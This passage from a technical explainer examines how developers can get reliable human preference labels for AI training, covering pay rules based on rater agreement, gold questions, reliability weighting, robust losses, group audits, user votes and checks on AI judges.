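A colleague will therefore call it unsafe with probability 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%, and safe with probability 62.5%. The rater earns more by reporting "safe", so the pay rule discourages the warnings the developer wants. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes this as over-reporting of the majority signal. Raters earn the most by reporting honestly only if their own impression is the one a colleague is most likely to have.

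*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that no payment rule makes honesty strictly the best choice whatever raters believe beforehand, so a rule that does reward honesty this way has to assume something about those beliefs. If two raters have seen different things but expect the same answer from a colleague, any given report has the same expected pay for both, so they will choose the same report and one of them will be lying.

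Comparisons between two answers are a more favorable case. When the order is shuffled, both answers are equally likely beforehand to be chosen, so a rater who prefers A should expect a colleague to choose A 62.5% of the time. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) generalize this to rankings. They assume that all items look equally promising beforehand, and that raters are more likely to see any two items in the right order than in the wrong one. If a rater's colleagues report honestly, honest reporting gives that rater at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given level of pay. This holds even if some raters are much noisier than others.

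The proof doesn't cover raters who know that their tastes are unusual. In the earlier example with an 80–20 split over frank and cautious answers, a minority rater who votes for the frank answer matches a random colleague 26% of the time. Voting for the cautious one raises that to 74%. Minority raters who were paid for agreement would learn to hide their view, and nobody could recover it from the data.

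Paying raters for agreement also requires more than one rater to judge the same item, and in the mixed design only about a quarter of judgments have another rater's answer to compare against. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement for pairwise comparisons by scoring each rater against two others who judged related pairs. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic data and a public dataset of sushi preferences, but did not use it to pay anyone.

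Raters can also coordinate without talking to each other. Raters who all pick the longer answer always agree, while honest raters agree 62.5% of the time, so picking by length earns 60% more for almost no work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that where such easy cues exist, no general rule based only on raters' reports can guarantee that honest work pays best. They also studied a simpler rule, which pays for matching a trusted evaluator on some items and a flat rate on the others. It gave stronger guarantees than the agreement schemes they examined and needed fewer trusted checks. Their running example was students grading each other's essays, but preference raters can see length just as easily. A developer with gold questions should therefore tie pay to those and use agreement only to decide whose work to review.

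### Combining the steps

Each method leaves some errors for another to handle, so a developer can use several in sequence.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Screen applicants with gold questions | People who click at random | Evidence that gold scores sort raters; inference that the trained model improves |
| Log a lasting ID with every label | Bad raters whom nobody can trace later | Inference: the later checks on raters depend on it |
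| Weight labels by rater reliability | Differences in skill among those who pass | Evidence of better models on MultiPref, though dropping contested pairs may explain part of it |
| Train with a robust loss | Random slips that remain | Proofs for random flips; mixed results in experiments |
| Audit by topic | Subtle raters | Inference from arithmetic |
| Audit by group | Careful minorities treated as unreliable | Simulations that show the problem; inference that an audit would catch it |

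None of the studies above tests the whole sequence, and some steps can interfere with each other. Suppose honest raters prefer A 90% of the time but make mistakes on 10% of their votes, and a fifth of the workforce clicks at random. The overall noise rate is 18%. If the developer removes the clickers, A wins 82% of the remaining votes. Correcting for 18% noise would then put the preference for A at (0.82 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 1 instead of 0.9, which sets off the runaway training described earlier. The developer therefore has to measure the noise rate again after each cleaning step.

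Using both rater weights and a robust loss can correct for the same errors twice. One way to avoid this is to give each rater their own noise rate inside the loss, as RE-PO does. A prior like the one Pullin and colleagues use would stop a few unlucky labels from making a new rater look unreliable.

Reliability can vary by question as well as by person. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater can judge a given comparison. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy. With this adjustment, a rater who can't check medical claims could still have full influence when judging tone.

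To audit the screening by group, the developer can compare how often each group fails it. Suppose 4 of 20 minority raters and 4 of 80 majority raters fail. By chance alone, at least four of the eight failures would be in the minority about 5% of the time. That is enough reason to read the failed answers, but it doesn't prove that the test is unfair.

The next table shows how each kind of rater fares under the main methods.

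| Rater | Exclusion | Weighting by reliability | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Works with enough gold questions or overlap | Works | Works if the order of answers is random, but needs more data |
| Unskilled | Discards useful labels | Works well, especially if weights vary by subject | Works if errors are independent |
| Consistently biased | Works only if gold questions set the bias against quality | Fails if most raters share the bias | Fails |
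| AI-using | Often fails, since a good chatbot passes the test | Can give these raters extra weight | Fails on mistakes that chatbots share |
| Hostile | Works if they are hostile on the test too | Works, and can even reverse their votes | Works while they are few and spread evenly |
| Coordinated | Gold questions can work; checks on agreement can backfire | Can backfire unless it groups similar raters | Fails where they outnumber honest raters |
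| Subtle | Usually fails | Fails, since their overall record is good | Fails on the chosen topic |
| Holder of a minority view | Removes them if it relies on agreement | Lowers their influence | Erases their view if the noise rate is too high |

Most of these entries follow from the theory and simulations in earlier sections, and few come from preference training with real raters.

### When there is nobody to screen

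Chatbot users never took an entry test, and many vote only a few times. If a developer shows a user five comparisons with known answers and requires at least four right, an honest user who is 75% accurate passes 63% of the time and someone clicking at random passes 19% of the time, so the test is too unreliable for deciding whose votes to keep. Users also write their own prompts, so two users rarely judge the same comparison. Caps on each account's influence still help, within the limits described earlier.

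The developer can instead estimate the reliability of the whole channel. Suppose trusted raters who are right 75% of the time judge 400 replies or pairs that users have voted on, without seeing the votes. If they agree with the users 60% of the time and the two groups make independent errors, the users' accuracy is 70%. One vote is then worth 0.16 clean labels, so 100,000 votes would equal 16,000 clean labels. However, 400 checks measure the agreement rate only to within 5 percentage points, and users' accuracy only to within 10. The average also does not measure accuracy on a topic where one group casts most of the votes, so the developer has to check sensitive topics separately.

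A developer who uses an AI judge doesn't need to screen people, but does need to evaluate the judge, a single rater that produces a great many labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders and with 165 crowd workers on text-labeling tasks from published research. The models' agreement with the coders closely tracked the coders' agreement with each other, and both were lower on less reliable tasks. The crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did throughout. On text-labeling tasks like these, an AI judge may be a better rater than many of the people a developer could hire cheaply.

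If one model supplies every judgment, it can repeat the same mistake on all similar pairs. Asking it about each pair three times mainly measures its consistency. A committee of different models did better than a single judge in Yeh and Li's data-cleaning experiments, though models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. Updating the judge can also change its errors, so the developer should log the model version with each label and repeat the checks after every update, as if a new rater had joined.

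Those checks need people who haven't seen the model's answer. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them, and that the suggestions made them more confident but no faster. Evaluating models against these assisted labels raised F1 scores by as much as 0.56 for some labels, compared with an unassisted human baseline. A developer who asks raters to approve an AI judge's choices would therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy. In the mixed design, the 1,500 judgments set aside for gold questions could go to blind human checks instead, spread across topics to improve the chance of detecting a shared error in any one of them.
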